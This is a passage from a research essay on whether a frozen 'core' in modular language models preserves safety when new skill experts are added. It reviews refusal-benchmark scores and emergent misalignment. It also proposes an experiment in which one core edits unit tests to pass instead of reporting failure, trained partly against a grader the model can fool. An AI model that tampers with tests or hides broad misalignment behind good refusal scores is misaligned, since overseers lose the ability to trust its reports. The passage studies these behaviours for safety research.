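BAR is the only modular model in this literature with safety scores for adding and replacing skills. Morrison and colleagues trained a safety expert on examples of when to refuse and when to comply. They measured safety on five benchmarks. Four test responses to harmful requests and attempts to trick the model, and the fifth checks that it doesn't refuse harmless requests. The starting model scored 51.3. The table gives the score after they paired the frozen anchor with one new expert and fine-tuned that expert on examples.

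| New expert | Trained only on its own field | With general examples mixed in |
|---|---|---|
| Math | 43.2 | 72.7 |
| Code | 65.4 | 77.3 |
| Tool use | 73.2 | 79.1 |

The anchor's weights were the same in all six cases, yet the scores ranged from 43 to 79. These measurements support the argument from the logit example, but the test isn't perfectly clean because the embeddings and output layer also changed. Each new expert also started from the model before post-training, so part of the network had never learned the anchor's conduct.

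The tool-use expert trained only on its own field did much better on harmful requests, but its score for answering harmless ones fell from 100 to 62.8. The improvement on harmful requests therefore doesn't necessarily mean better judgment.

Morrison and colleagues then combined the experts one at a time. The safety score rose to 69.5 with math, 72.4 with code, 74.9 with tool use and 94.0 with the safety expert. Because the safety expert came last, this sequence doesn't show what happens when a developer adds a skill to a model that is already safe. Replacing other experts while keeping the safety expert fixed is a closer test. A better math expert raised the score from 92.9 to 94.0, and a better code expert lowered it from 94.3 to 94.0.

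These encouraging results are the best available evidence for the frozen-core plan. But after each replacement, the developers retrained the router on a sample that included safety examples, so the model could relearn when to use the safety expert. The developers also credit modularity with preventing later training from eroding safety. The comparison only weakly supports this claim, because a single model trained on the new fields in sequence scored 93.1.

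Refusal benchmarks might also miss broader misalignment. Betley and colleagues found that their insecure-code models usually kept refusing explicitly harmful requests while giving misaligned answers to innocent ones. A model could therefore keep a score of 94 on BAR's tests despite having picked up a broad tendency to deceive.

### Before or after pretraining

A language model doesn't acquire an assistant's values until post-training. A developer who wants those values in a frozen core can therefore either finish the assistant first and add modules afterwards, as BAR does, or build the modules during pretraining, as GRAM does, and teach the values later.

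Cloud and colleagues failed to apply Expand, Route, Ablate after pretraining, but this doesn't rule out the first option. They doubted that fine-tuning could work, though they acknowledged that they might only lack imagination and noted that training an adapter is a special case of gradient routing. Their task was to move knowledge the model already had into a removable part. Placing *new* learning in a new part is easier, and GRAFT did this after pretraining. For skills, the frozen-core plan needs only this. Values are harder, because the model learned its good and bad characters during pretraining, before anyone could assign them to a part of the network.

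Betley and colleagues found emergent misalignment in a base model that had never had any safety training, so waiting until after post-training to fine-tune isn't the cause.

The second option is untested, and Roland and colleagues think post-training could strengthen or erode the separation between GRAM's modules. If post-training ran with every module off, the model would not have been trained to behave well while using its virology module. With the modules on, some of the good behavior might end up inside them and disappear whenever the developer switched one off. A compromise would be to switch modules on at random during post-training, as GRAM already does with general text so that the core works either way. That seems worth trying, but the developer would have to know all the modules before teaching the values, which removes much of the appeal of adding skills later.

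### An experiment that would decide the matter

A good test would use two cores with opposite dispositions, both made from the same trained assistant. When they can't solve a programming problem, one would report failure honestly and the other would edit the tests. The developer would freeze both cores, then give each a new module of the same size, trained on the same data in a programming language that neither core knows.

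If the core controls behavior, the first combined model should stay honest and the second should keep cheating, even on problems they can solve only with the module. If they end up behaving alike, the skill's training data has determined their behavior rather than the frozen weights. The test should include three kinds of skill data: clean examples, examples with occasional errors, and reinforcement learning with a grader that the model can fool. The third matters most because it is the only one that rewards cheating.

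A third pair of models would learn the same skill with all their weights free to change. If their values drifted no further than those of the models with frozen weights, the only benefit of freezing would be that the training could be undone.

Besides refusals, the measurements would need to cover open questions of the kind that revealed emergent misalignment, prompts that closely resemble the skill's training data, and several modules switched on together. They should record the margin between honest and dishonest answers as well as how often the model cheats, because a module could remove most of the core's margin without yet changing which answer the model chooses.

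Even then, there would be no record of how a core that can't program behaves when it could tamper with a program's tests, because it has never had the chance. The two cores avoid this problem by learning their dispositions on languages they do know, but then the experiment also depends on whether a habit learned in Python carries over to a language the core has never seen. If it doesn't, the combined model could misbehave even if the module didn't push it toward misbehavior.
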